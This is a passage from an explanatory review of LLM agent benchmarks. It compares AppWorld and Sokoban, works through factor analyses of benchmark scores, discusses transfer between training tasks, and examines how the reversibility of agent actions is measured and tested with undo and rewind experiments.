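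A simulator also can't supply missing facts, such as which Sam paid for Maya's pizza. The agent has to find these before it acts, and sometimes the best source is the user. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) extends AppWorld with goals that are impossible or unclear, or that need the user's confirmation, and checks whether the agent asks everything it needs to. It doesn't penalise extra questions, because many are reasonable, so an agent could do well on that measure by asking about everything. How much the reply matters in practice depends on how many real actions are irreversible.

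### Thinking longer or acting more

If actions bring new information, an agent with a limited budget may do better to take more steps than to think longer before each one. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, tested this idea with Gemma 3 12B, an open model, on 62 website tasks from WebArena. The tasks typically need about six steps, and the limit was 30. The researchers compared three ways of using extra computation:

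- When the agent declared the task finished, a prompt asked it to check again, and it could then carry on acting.
- Before each action, a prompt told the agent to think again.
- At each step, the model proposed several actions and took the most common one.

Checking again raised the success rate from about 24% to at least 28%. With a similar number of tokens, the other two methods gained less than 3 points. Shen and colleagues explain that an agent that thinks longer only reworks what it already knows, whereas it can learn something new by taking another step. An agent choosing a hotel, for example, can't find a better one by thinking harder about the one it has already seen.

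The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because prompting the agent to check again also prompts it to think. In one run, the agent stopped when it saw the right address on the page, then realised on reflection, without any new information, that the task was to change the address. The gain is also small, about three tasks out of 62, and too many checks made the agent abandon correct answers. Brief reasoning before each action had already helped more than either kind of extra effort, raising the agent's success rate from 14.8% to 23.8%.

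Shen and colleagues then trained the model with a step limit that rose gradually, so that it first learned to finish tasks and later to explore. This raised its success rate by 8 points on WebArena and by 9 points on WebVoyager, another website benchmark. The higher limits on turns and text that helped Pu and colleagues' trained agent also helped their model before training, raising its score on AppWorld's normal test set from 22.8% to 32.4%.

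Extra steps don't always help. In PlanBench-XL, whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models gained less than 5 points, even though the instruction revealed that something was wrong. More thinking did help in ARC-AGI-3, where every action counts against the score but thinking doesn't. Rodionov compared two reasoning settings in four versions of the agent. The higher setting improved every version with both models in the main study, and with GPT-5.5 it raised the average score from 58.5% to 72.5%.

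The best division therefore depends on what the agent gives up by taking a step and what it can learn from it. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) treats the timing of reasoning as a separate problem and uses AppWorld as one of its tests. In AppWorld, searching the contacts takes one turn out of dozens and may return a fact that the agent could not have worked out, whereas a move in Sokoban reveals only what the agent could have predicted from the opening map.

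## Do the two scores measure two abilities or one?

These arguments all depend on the assumption that using feedback and planning ahead are separate abilities. But models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at coding, science questions and office tasks, so a single general ability may determine most benchmark scores. If so, a model's AppWorld score is a fair guide to its Sokoban score, and the second benchmark adds little information.

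### Correlation and factor analysis

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on an app benchmark and 10, 50, 30 and 70 on a puzzle benchmark. To put the scores on a common scale, subtract each benchmark's average (50 and 40) and divide by its standard deviation, which is about 22.4 for both. Then multiply each model's two results together and average the products:

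r = (1/n) Σ z_app z_puzzle = 0.8

Here n is the number of models and each z is a rescaled score. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. A rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores.

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved abilities, called latent factors, that could produce all the correlations among a set of tests. With one factor, the model for test i is

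z_i = λ_i f + e_i

where f is a model's level of the ability, λ_i is the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on the ability), and e_i covers everything else, including luck. If the "everything else" in one test is unrelated to that in another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

r_ij = λ_i λ_j

Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.72. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that comes from the factor, here 81% and 64%.

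### One large factor

A lot of data supports the one-ability view. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, long documents and agent tasks. They compared the data with random numbers to decide how many factors to keep, and found only one factor larger than chance would produce. It accounted for 75% of the variation, which is the average of the ten squared loadings.

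Two of the ten benchmarks test agents. Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, had a loading of 0.834 on the general factor, and τ-Bench, which simulates customer service, had 0.818. So agent scores mostly follow the general factor too. The remaining variation, about 30% in each, includes luck as well as any skill specific to agents. None of the ten benchmarks resembles Sokoban, so the analysis can't show whether a planning puzzle would fit the pattern.

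Earlier studies also found that most scores rise together, but they disagreed about the number of factors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews three of them:

| Study | Models | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | Three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | A general factor with 65.6% of the variation, and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge |
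| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | Three components with 96.7% of the variation, about 80% of it in the first |

The three-factor result is the weakest of these, because its statistical fit was well below the usual standard and its factors correlated with one another. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which may not cover all the relevant abilities. A factor can appear only if several of the tests depend on it.

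Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. Across 4,395 open models, scores on any two of 19 types of reasoning question had an average rank correlation of 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict, the average fell to 0.48.

An ordinary factor analysis of the same data gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. Kearns's own model adds size as an influence on the abilities and lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In this model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

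The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, because a version with the curve but without size gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The split is therefore not good evidence that the dominant factor was only size. All three factors still correlated with size, so they could reflect a more general ability. Kearns's model predicted scores on unseen question types slightly better than a rival method, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64).

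### A second component called "Claudiness"

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, features agent tasks more heavily. It uses principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sums of scores that vary most. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding and games.

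The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights on simulated office work, two sets of desktop computer tasks and Factorio, a game about building factories. It had negative weights on two visual tests and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the component's name.

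This gives some support to testing agents separately from other models, but little to pairing AppWorld with Sokoban. The component separates agent tasks from vision and mathematics, but shows no sign of separating tool use from planning ahead. Factorio involves a lot of planning, yet its weight (0.33) is close to those of the desktop tasks (0.37 and 0.35). The analysis filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have hidden smaller differences.

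Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so training that improves this ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Both would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

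Which explanation is right matters a lot for Skill-SD. The correlations come mostly from models that developers trained on many kinds of tasks. A researcher who trains a small model only on app tasks can't assume that its puzzle score will also rise, even if the two scores correlate at 0.9 among commercial models.

### When agent scores don't follow general scores

Some results seem to contradict the general factor. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models' published scores on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding with their scores on four agent benchmarks. The correlations were weak and mostly negative. Six models with almost the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by about 30 points on the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

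Qin and colleagues conclude that agent tasks require distinct skills. That may be true, but a sample like theirs can hide a strong relationship. One problem is the number of models. If the true correlation is 0.6, this is where the observed one will fall in 95% of samples, using a standard approximation:

| Models in the sample | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.04 to 0.87 |
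| 29 | 0.30 to 0.79 |
| 156 | 0.49 to 0.69 |

A sample of only 12 models can therefore show almost no correlation even when the true correlation is substantial, though it would rarely show a negative one. Some of Qin and colleagues' comparisons had fewer than 12 models because developers hadn't published every score.

A narrow range of ability also weakens a correlation. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. If a sample has only a fraction u of the normal spread on one test, a correlation of r shrinks to

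r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.25, the expected correlation is 0.32. A sample of 12 models would then give a negative correlation about one time in six. Most of Qin and colleagues' models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and the mathematics test, so the narrow range of scores probably had a large effect.

Their comparison also used two different versions of each model. The general scores came from base models, which have only learned to continue text, while the agent scores came from the finished models. Developers do much of their agent training between those two stages. The low correlations may therefore reflect how much that training varies, and be weak evidence of how a finished model's general and agent scores are related.

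A wide range has the opposite effect. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and correlations were nearly as high across subjects as within them. But it notes that some benchmarks include models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also shared only a few models.

Model size can create a correlation in the same way. Suppose size correlates at 0.7 with both app scores and puzzle scores, and the two scores have nothing else in common. They will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, but the correlation will be zero among models of equal size. However, if larger models do better because they have more general ability, removing the effect of size also removes part of the ability under study. Kearns's figures of 0.64 and 0.48 therefore measure different things, and the lower one isn't necessarily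 more accurate.

*PACE*, by Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), is a useful contrast to APTBench. They searched about 60,000 questions from 19 non-agent benchmarks for small sets that would predict scores on four agent benchmarks. On models they had left out of the search, the predictions were off by less than 4 points on average, and their rank correlation with the real scores was above 0.80.

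General questions therefore contain a lot of information about agent performance, at least among the 14 models in the study. But tool use and planning could still be quite separate abilities. The pool included tests of planning and of tool calling, and the method could choose whichever questions suited each agent benchmark, so a mixture of both kinds could predict the scores.

### Why a pair of scores can't settle it

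Suppose someone ran AppWorld and Sokoban on a large and varied set of models and found a correlation of 0.6. Each of these explanations would fit:

| Explanation | AppWorld loading | Sokoban loading | Correlation between abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability, equally important in both | 0.77 | 0.77 | – |
| One ability, more important in AppWorld | 0.95 | 0.63 | – |
| Two related abilities | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

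The numbers in each row multiply to about 0.6, but the practical conclusions differ. In the second row, AppWorld is almost a pure measure of the general ability, while 60% of the variation in Sokoban comes from luck or from something AppWorld doesn't measure. In the third row, Sokoban is a good test of a separate ability. Testing more models would make the correlation more precise, but it would still fit all three explanations.

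Two tests don't provide enough data to determine a one-factor model. The model has four unknowns (two loadings and two amounts of leftover variation), but the scores supply only three numbers (the variation in each test and the correlation between them).

With three tests, there are six of each, and it is possible to solve for the loadings. If tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.6, tests 1 and 3 at 0.4, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.375, then

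λ₁² = (r₁₂ × r₁₃) / r₂₃ = (0.6 × 0.4) / 0.375 = 0.64

so the loading of test 1 is 0.8. But with as many unknowns as data, the model fits these numbers perfectly whether or not it is true. A fourth test gives ten numbers for eight unknowns, so the one-factor model can finally fail.

To tell whether the scores measure one ability or two, a researcher needs several tests of each proposed ability. Suppose there are two app benchmarks and two planning benchmarks, all with loadings of 0.8. If they measure a single ability, every pair will correlate at 0.64. If they measure two abilities that correlate at 0.5, pairs of the same kind will still correlate at 0.64, but mixed pairs will correlate at only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. That difference is the evidence for two abilities, and a researcher with only one benchmark of each kind couldn't see it.

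Each ability needs at least two tests. With two, the two-ability model has nine unknowns and ten numbers to fit, but the unknowns can't be determined if the abilities are unrelated, because each pair of tests must then be fitted separately. Three tests per ability is safer, with 13 unknowns and 21 numbers. The tests of each ability should also differ in format. If all three planning tests used maps made of text characters, the "planning" factor might actually be skill at reading such maps, which several open models lacked in the Sokoban tests described earlier.

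Haznitrama and colleagues say a valid factor analysis requires more than 100 models. With 100 models, a true correlation of 0.6 would usually be measured as between 0.46 and 0.71, which is precise enough to tell 0.64 from 0.32. The models also have to be reasonably independent. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591, partly because many were near-copies of others. The versions compared in Skill-SD all descend from one small model, so they aren't independent enough for this analysis.

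### Training on one task and testing on another

A more direct test is to train an agent on one kind of task and measure it on the other. If practice on Sokoban makes an agent better at app tasks, the two must have something in common. Such transfer should be routine if both scores measure one underlying ability.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, one-box Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The untrained model could hardly do anything in SciWorld, so in the main series the researchers first had it imitate example attempts from every environment except Sokoban. These are the success rates after reinforcement learning, with each row a separate copy of the model:

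| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Each copy improved greatly on its own task and got worse at the other three. (Another table in the paper gives the ALFWorld copy 17.8% on WebShop instead of 30.5%, which would be an even larger loss.) In a second series, without the imitation stage, four of the six scores on other tasks fell and two rose by 1.5 points or less.

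According to the paper's abstract, training on Sokoban leads to "stronger generalization" in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld does. But both lowered the model's SciWorld score, which fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after Sokoban training and to 10.0% after ALFWorld training.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves other skills better when the environment gives the agent more to read and requires more planning. Their evidence about planning is weak because they measured the need for it by the average length of an attempt and counted every failure as 50 steps. This makes tasks that the model often fails seem to need more planning. Ranking the four environments by this measure gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the starting model's failure rate.

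They have better evidence about reading, because they tested it directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to the training environments. Scores on other tasks mostly rose. In the series without imitation, the copy trained on Sokoban scored 24.8% on WebShop with the added text and 15.0% without it, compared with 34.4% before training. Part of the damage from narrow training therefore seems to come from how the agent learns to read its surroundings, which has little to do with planning or recovery.

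These losses are evidence against the extreme version of the deep world, in which any real improvement spreads to everything. They are poor evidence that tool use and planning are separate abilities, because training also failed to transfer between tasks of the same kind. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving and using objects through text commands, yet training on ALFWorld hurt the model's performance in SciWorld more than training on Sokoban did. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) also describes a model trained on ALFWorld that got stuck repeating the same searches and answers when it had to answer questions with a search tool. Both tasks depend on feedback, so a general skill at using feedback should have carried over.

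A model's score can also fall while the underlying ability remains. Reinforcement learning may teach it habits that suit one environment but lower its scores in others, such as how it phrases commands or when it stops. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the imitation stage made later drops in score smaller on the tasks it covered and larger on Sokoban, which it left out. That pattern looks like forgetting, and a model can forget one task while learning another even if both draw on the same ability.

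Other studies disagree about whether training on puzzles transfers. *CARL* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement training on Blocksworld lowered a model's performance on ALFWorld below its starting point. *CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way, did transfer to ALFWorld and WebShop without any practice there. It used the same 4-billion-parameter model as Skill-SD.

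Their method may explain part of the difference. Instead of rewarding only a win, it uses a conventional game-solving program to score every move. If N(s) is the smallest number of moves needed to win from state s, then a move from s to s′ earns

N(s) − N(s′)

A move that brings the solution one step closer earns 1, and a pointless one earns 0. The formula would give a move into a dead end an infinite penalty, so the researchers set its value at −N(s). In the two-box level described earlier, which takes eleven moves, the first step of the solution earns 1 and the tempting push into a dead end earns −11. Before training, the researchers compress the values so that the rare large penalties don't dominate. The model learns from these values which individual moves make a level unsolvable.

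Foresight has little chance to help with the household chores in ALFWorld or the shopping in WebShop, because few mistakes there are permanent. Instead of foresight, the model may have learned to follow the required format, keep track of a changing situation or avoid repeating itself, any of which would help in almost every environment. It is also hard to know how much Sokoban contributed, because training included three games.

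A control group could help narrow down what the two scores have in common. One copy of a model would train on Sokoban levels where the obvious push is a mistake. Another would train for just as long on SokoBench's one-way corridors, which use the same symbols and commands but require no planning. Both copies would then attempt AppWorld tasks. If they improved equally, the common factor would probably be something like reading or persistence. If the Sokoban copy improved more, planning would be the likelier explanation, especially if its extra successes came on tasks where an early mistake has serious consequences.

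## Is reversibility what separates the two tests?

Even if AppWorld and Sokoban measure different abilities, reversibility may not be the reason. In Skill-SD, Wang and colleagues report that the method that puts lessons in the agent's own prompt scored 42.1% on AppWorld and 20.3% on Sokoban. Any of the differences below could produce a gap like this.

| Difference | AppWorld | Sokoban | A way to test its effect |
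|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Names, messages and records | Positions on a map | Describe the level in words or coordinates |
| Information | Mostly hidden until the agent looks it up | All visible from the start | Give the app agent the relevant records at the start |
| Documentation | Specifications for 457 commands | Four moves, explained in the prompt | Put the necessary specifications in the prompt |
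| One action | Code with any number of calls | One move | Allow only one call per turn |
| Training data | Probably a lot of similar code | Probably few similar puzzles | Give the app commands invented names |
| Limit | 40 turns | 40 moves | Raise both limits until scores stop rising |
| Mistakes | Usually repairable | Often fatal | Add an undo command |

Another difference between the tests can cause failures that look like the effect of irreversibility. If an agent misreads the map and pushes a box into a corner, the log shows a fatal push. But an agent that can't read the map would probably fail even if it could undo the push. Several open models had trouble reading Sokoban boards.

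The size of the gap also depends on how hard the researchers make each test. Adding a third box would lower most agents' Sokoban scores without changing the rules for pushing. Skill-SD's final scores of 64.9% and 62.5% therefore don't show that the two environments are about equally difficult.

### Both tests mix reversible and irreversible actions

AppWorld contains actions that an agent can't undo. In the invented pizza task, a payment to the wrong Sam made success impossible. In the real Spotify task, closing the account before saving the songs would probably have done the same.

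Sokoban has many moves that an agent can undo. In the eleven-move solution to the two-box level, eight moves only walk the player to another square, and the player can undo each by stepping back. The other three push a box, and none of those pushes is reversible. For example, move 5 pushes a box from c1 to b1. To push it back, the player would have to stand on a1, which the player can reach only through b1.

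All three irreversible pushes are correct and every solution needs them, while the mistaken push after move 6 is reversible. An agent that refused to do anything irreversible would never solve this level or pay for Maya's pizza. The important thing about an action is whether the agent can still reach the goal afterwards.

### Measuring reversibility

Researchers have proposed finer measures than a simple division into reversible and irreversible environments. Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's tools into four classes:

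- Idempotent tools, in their use of the word, change nothing outside the agent. Reading a file is an example.
- Reversible tools have an exact inverse, as creating a file does.
- Compensable tools have no exact inverse, but the agent can make up for their effects, for instance by sending a correction after a wrong email.
- Irreversible tools have effects that the agent can't make up for at an acceptable cost, such as a settled payment.

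The reversibility ratio of a task T is the share of its tools in the first two classes:

ρ(T) = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / (all tools available)

The agent in the dinner example has four tools, which read calendars, search for restaurants, make bookings and send emails. The first two change nothing, while bookings and emails have no exact inverse, so ρ = 2/4 = 0.5.

This ratio is a poor measure of how dangerous the task is. If the agent has £40 for deposits, one wrong booking makes success impossible. If it has £100, it can afford to lose a deposit and book again, but the ratio is still 0.5. Adding four tools for looking up maps, menus, reviews and the weather would raise the ratio to 0.75 without making a wrong booking any less costly.

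Zhai and colleagues also infer that an agent taking n steps should expect at least (1 − ρ)n actions that it can't fully undo if it later has to change course. This doesn't follow, because agents use some tools more than others. Arranging the dinner takes three calendar readings, one search, one booking and two emails. Only three of these seven steps have no exact inverse, which is below the formula's minimum of 3.5.

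The experiment tested whether a lower ratio makes it harder to adapt. An agent based on DeepSeek-V3 planned events, arranged travel or prepared reports with simulated tools. Partway through, the user changed the request, usually in a way that conflicted with something the agent had just done. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table compares an agent that knew about the change from the start, one that went back and dealt with the conflicting action, and one that simply carried on with the new request.

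| Reversibility ratio | Knew from the start | Went back | Carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 0.75 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 2.78 |
| 0.50 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 2.96 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.92 |

In Zhai and colleagues' table, the gap between the first two agents is largest at a ratio of 0.75, where it is 0.77, and is only 0.44 at 0.25. Their text instead says that the gap grows from 0.19 at a ratio of 1.00 to 0.87 at 0.25. Going by the table, having some tools without an exact inverse seems to matter, but having more of them doesn't steadily widen the gap. The agent that knew from the start also did worse at lower ratios, although it had nothing to correct, so the tasks probably became harder in some other way too.

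*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes to sort 536 tools from 20 servers that use MCP, a standard for connecting agents to software.

| Class | Meaning | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | 3.4% |
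| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | 21.5% |

These labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, spread across the classes, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the draft. Sufi put 67 tools in a less reversible class than the draft had, and 6 in a more reversible one. The draft had placed 31 of the sampled tools in R1, but Sufi placed only two tools there.

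Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the review doesn't show how accurate the labels are. Sufi, a co-author, approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. But the disagreements show that the classes leave room for judgement, for example about whether an outsider might have seen a change, so two teams could easily give the same environment different reversibility scores.

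The right class can also depend on the state of the environment. Waghmare and Sufi tested undo procedures on Git, a program that records versions of files. The standard way to undo a commit (a saved version) worked in ordinary cases, but during an unfinished merge of two versions it lost the record of the merge. In another test, restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit but also erased a colleague's later work. Sokoban is an extreme case, because "up" can be a harmless step in one position and a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable in another, so no fixed label for the four moves would be informative.

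*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action from 0 to 1 by how well other actions can undo it, and gives a sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, because one step can ruin a task. But the correct solution to the two-box level and the fatal first push would both score zero.

Counting the choices that lead to dead ends would be a better way to compare tests. At the start of the two-box level, the agent can reach two pushes, and one of them leads to a dead end. In a small Sokoban room, a search program could make this count at every position an agent visits. In AppWorld, a researcher could save the database before each call that changes something, then check afterwards whether any continuation would still pass the task's tests. That would be much more work, but it would show how often AppWorld agents face a choice that could lead to a dead end.

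### Mistakes with a price

Some mistakes don't prevent success but make it more expensive. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on travel-planning tasks in which every tool call has a price. The agent has to finish the task as cheaply as possible.

A five-step task has one basic tool for each step, and each tool has a price between 15 and 25. A combined tool does several consecutive steps in one call. Its price is the total for its parts plus a random amount, which can be negative. Suppose searching for hotels costs 18, filtering the results costs 20, and a tool that does both costs 35. An agent that makes the two calls separately pays 3 more than necessary. It can't get the money back, but it can still finish the task.

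To find the cheapest route, the agent has to compare the ways of grouping the steps. Five steps have four boundaries, and a route can split or combine the steps at each one, which gives 2⁴ = 16 routes. The benchmark leaves out the tool that would do everything at once, so 15 remain. With eight steps there are 127. GPT-5 made exactly the cheapest sequence of calls in 95.5% of five-step tasks but in less than 75% of eight-step tasks.

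Graded costs can reveal differences that don't appear in a pass-or-fail score. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B found the cheapest sequence in 33.5% and 33.6% of tasks. But on the benchmark's measure of overspending, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.670 and Qwen3-32B averaged 0.108. Most of this difference came from runs with repeated or unnecessary calls. Without those runs, the averages were 0.130 and 0.108.

CostBench also shows that warning the agent matters. In some runs, the environment banned a tool and notified the agent, while in others it changed prices without notice. The unannounced price changes hurt performance more, even though bans had a larger effect on which sequence of tools was cheapest. GPT-5 lost about 20 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost 40 after price changes, while each lost roughly 5 to 10 after bans. In the hardest version with price changes, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence only 34.9%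 of the time.

AppWorld and Sokoban also differ in how clearly they signal mistakes, which is easy to confuse with reversibility. A badly formed AppWorld call usually produces an error message, whereas a push that makes a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable produces a map with no sign of an error. Agents might therefore do better in AppWorld partly because they find out about more of their mistakes.

### The same environment with and without undo

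The best way to measure the effect of reversibility is to change it and leave everything else alone. *REVERSAL-BENCH* does this for simulated robots, which learn by trial and error. In one task, a robot arm can push an object off a table and out of reach. In the reversible version, a tray within reach catches the object. Another task has a region that pulls the robot in too strongly for it to escape. In the reversible version, the pull is 80% of the robot's maximum force, so the robot can escape.

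Robots that had to continue without outside resets ended up trapped in nearly all runs of the harshest irreversible versions, and in none of the reversible ones. Pairing reversible and irreversible versions is a good model for tests of LLM agents, but the zero rate was guaranteed, because a robot counts as trapped only if it can't get back, and the reversible versions were built so that it always can. For LLM agents, a better measure would be how many tasks they complete in each version.

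*Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with a 4-billion-parameter language model on Sokoban, MineSweeper, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. In one condition, the agent could rewind the environment to an earlier state. Every run was limited to 60 calls to the model. The table shows success rates after standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) and after ReTRAIL, the paper's method, which trains the agent to use rewinding.

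| | GRPO, no rewind | GRPO, rewind | ReTRAIL, no rewind | ReTRAIL, rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 70.3% | 68.9% | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| MineSweeper | 54.6% | 51.6% | 58.8% | 63.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 48.9% | 47.5% | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| ALFWorld | 91.3% | 90.8% | 92.7% | 94.0% |

The agent with standard training gained nothing from the option to rewind, even in Sokoban. One likely reason is that an agent has to recognise a fatal push before it can decide to undo it, and an agent that could do so might not have made the push. Deciding whether to rewind also uses some of the budget.

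The experiment may also have kept the agent from undoing its worst mistakes, because even with rewinding, a run ended at the first irreversible failure. Such failures may have included getting a box stuck in a corner, which Ye and colleagues give as an example of an irreversible move.

In a third condition, agents had up to three attempts within the same budget, so they could continue after such failures. With standard training, the success rate on Sokoban rose to 82.8%, 13.9 points higher than with rewinding alone. The gain in ScienceWorld was only 4.6 points, although there was plenty of room for improvement. This suggests that fatal mistakes account for more of the failures in Sokoban, but the extra attempts also gave the agents a fresh start and notes on what had gone wrong.

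The ReTRAIL results are better evidence that irreversibility matters. Rewinding eliminated nearly half of this agent's failures in Sokoban but less than a fifth in each of the other environments. The agent trained with the option to rewind, so removing that option may have put it at a disadvantage. But the best Sokoban score of any method without rewinding was 78.9%, well below the agent's 87.5% with rewinding.

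Besides making actions reversible, however, rewinding removes the failed steps from the agent's prompt, replaces them with a short note and saves the agent from walking back. These benefits could explain the small gain in ALFWorld, where mistakes are rarely fatal, and may also explain some of the gain in Sokoban.

Undoing mistakes helped much more in *Learning to Undo* (2025), which reports that it raised total reward by about 55–66% in two small environments, compared with a basic form of reinforcement learning. The method itself estimates how reversible an action is and triggers the undo. The comparison with language models is loose, but it fits the idea that the hard part is knowing when to go back.

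### The same task planned whole or step by step

Sokoban and AppWorld both give the agent feedback after every action, so changing reversibility doesn't show how much an agent relies on feedback. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately by giving 12 models the same 300 tasks in two formats. In one, the model wrote a complete plan with all its tool calls. In the other, it received a record of the steps so far, including what the tools had returned, and chose only the next action. Another language model judged the answers.

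On average, the models got 42.3% of the complete plans and 76.1% of the next actions right. The strongest models had the smallest gaps between the two scores. GPT-5 scored 80.0% on complete plans and 87.3% on next actions, while Qwen3-VL-30B scored 15.7% and 68.7%. The two formats ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the second format added little for choosing between models as different as these.

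The 34-point average gap can't be attributed to feedback alone, because writing a whole plan also requires many more decisions than choosing one action. Simple compounding of errors doesn't explain the scores either. Many plans in the full benchmark have about ten steps. If GPT-5 got each step right 87.3% of the time and its errors were independent, it would write a correct ten-step plan about 26% of the time, far below its actual score of 80.0%. The two formats must therefore differ in something besides length, perhaps in how strictly the judge grades a single action.

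Another of their comparisons keeps the feedback the same. The model again sees the steps so far but has to predict the next one, two or three actions. Every model did worse as the number of actions rose. This is stronger evidence that looking further ahead is harder, although predicting three actions still gives a model more chances to make a mistake than predicting one.

None of this measures the effect of a fatal mistake, because the models only write plans and never carry them out. Even in the step-by-step format, they don't face the consequences of their own earlier choices, because the task supplies the previous steps.

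### A two-by-two experiment

A researcher could measure how much reversibility contributes to the difference between AppWorld and Sokoban by running both with and without an undo command. The command would bring back the previous map in Sokoban, and in AppWorld it would restore the database to its state before the agent's last turn. If Maya's agent paid the wrong Sam, undoing the payment would remove it from the records, and the agent could still pass every test.

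The scores below are invented. They show two ways the experiment could turn out.

| | Undo off | Undo on | Gain from undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome A:** apps | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| **Outcome A:** puzzle | 40% | 64% | 24 points |
| **Outcome B:** apps | 60% | 63% | 3 points |
| **Outcome B:** puzzle | 40% | 44% | 4 points |

A researcher who ran only the ordinary versions, as in Skill-SD, would see a 20-point gap in both outcomes and couldn't tell them apart. Comparing the puzzle with and without undo isolates the effect of reversibility on the puzzle, because the maps, rules and prompts are otherwise the same. In outcome A, that effect is 24 points.

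To see how much reversibility contributes to the gap between the tests, the researcher has to subtract the gain in the apps:

(64 − 40) − (66 − 60) = 18 points

In outcome A, undo removes 18 of the 20 points that separate the tests. In outcome B, it removes only 1, so the researcher should look for another cause, such as difficulty reading the map.

The limits on turns and moves should be generous in all four conditions. Otherwise an agent could run out of moves while undoing mistakes, and the command would seem less useful than it is.

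The results with rewinding also suggest adding a third condition, in which undo is automatic. In a small Sokoban room, a search program can immediately detect whether a push makes the level unsolvable. It could undo the push and show the agent the reason. If automatic undo raised the score but an undo command did not, the agent would be having trouble noticing fatal mistakes. If neither helped, fatal mistakes would probably not be the main problem.

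Skill-SD's test sets are too small for this experiment. With 57 app tasks and 64 levels, the 18-point difference in outcome A would have a standard error of about 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Using the same tasks with and without undo would help somewhat. With about 600 tasks of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 4 points. AppWorld's two test sets together contain 585 tasks, and the Sokoban generator can produce as many levels as needed.

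## What two scores say about general competence

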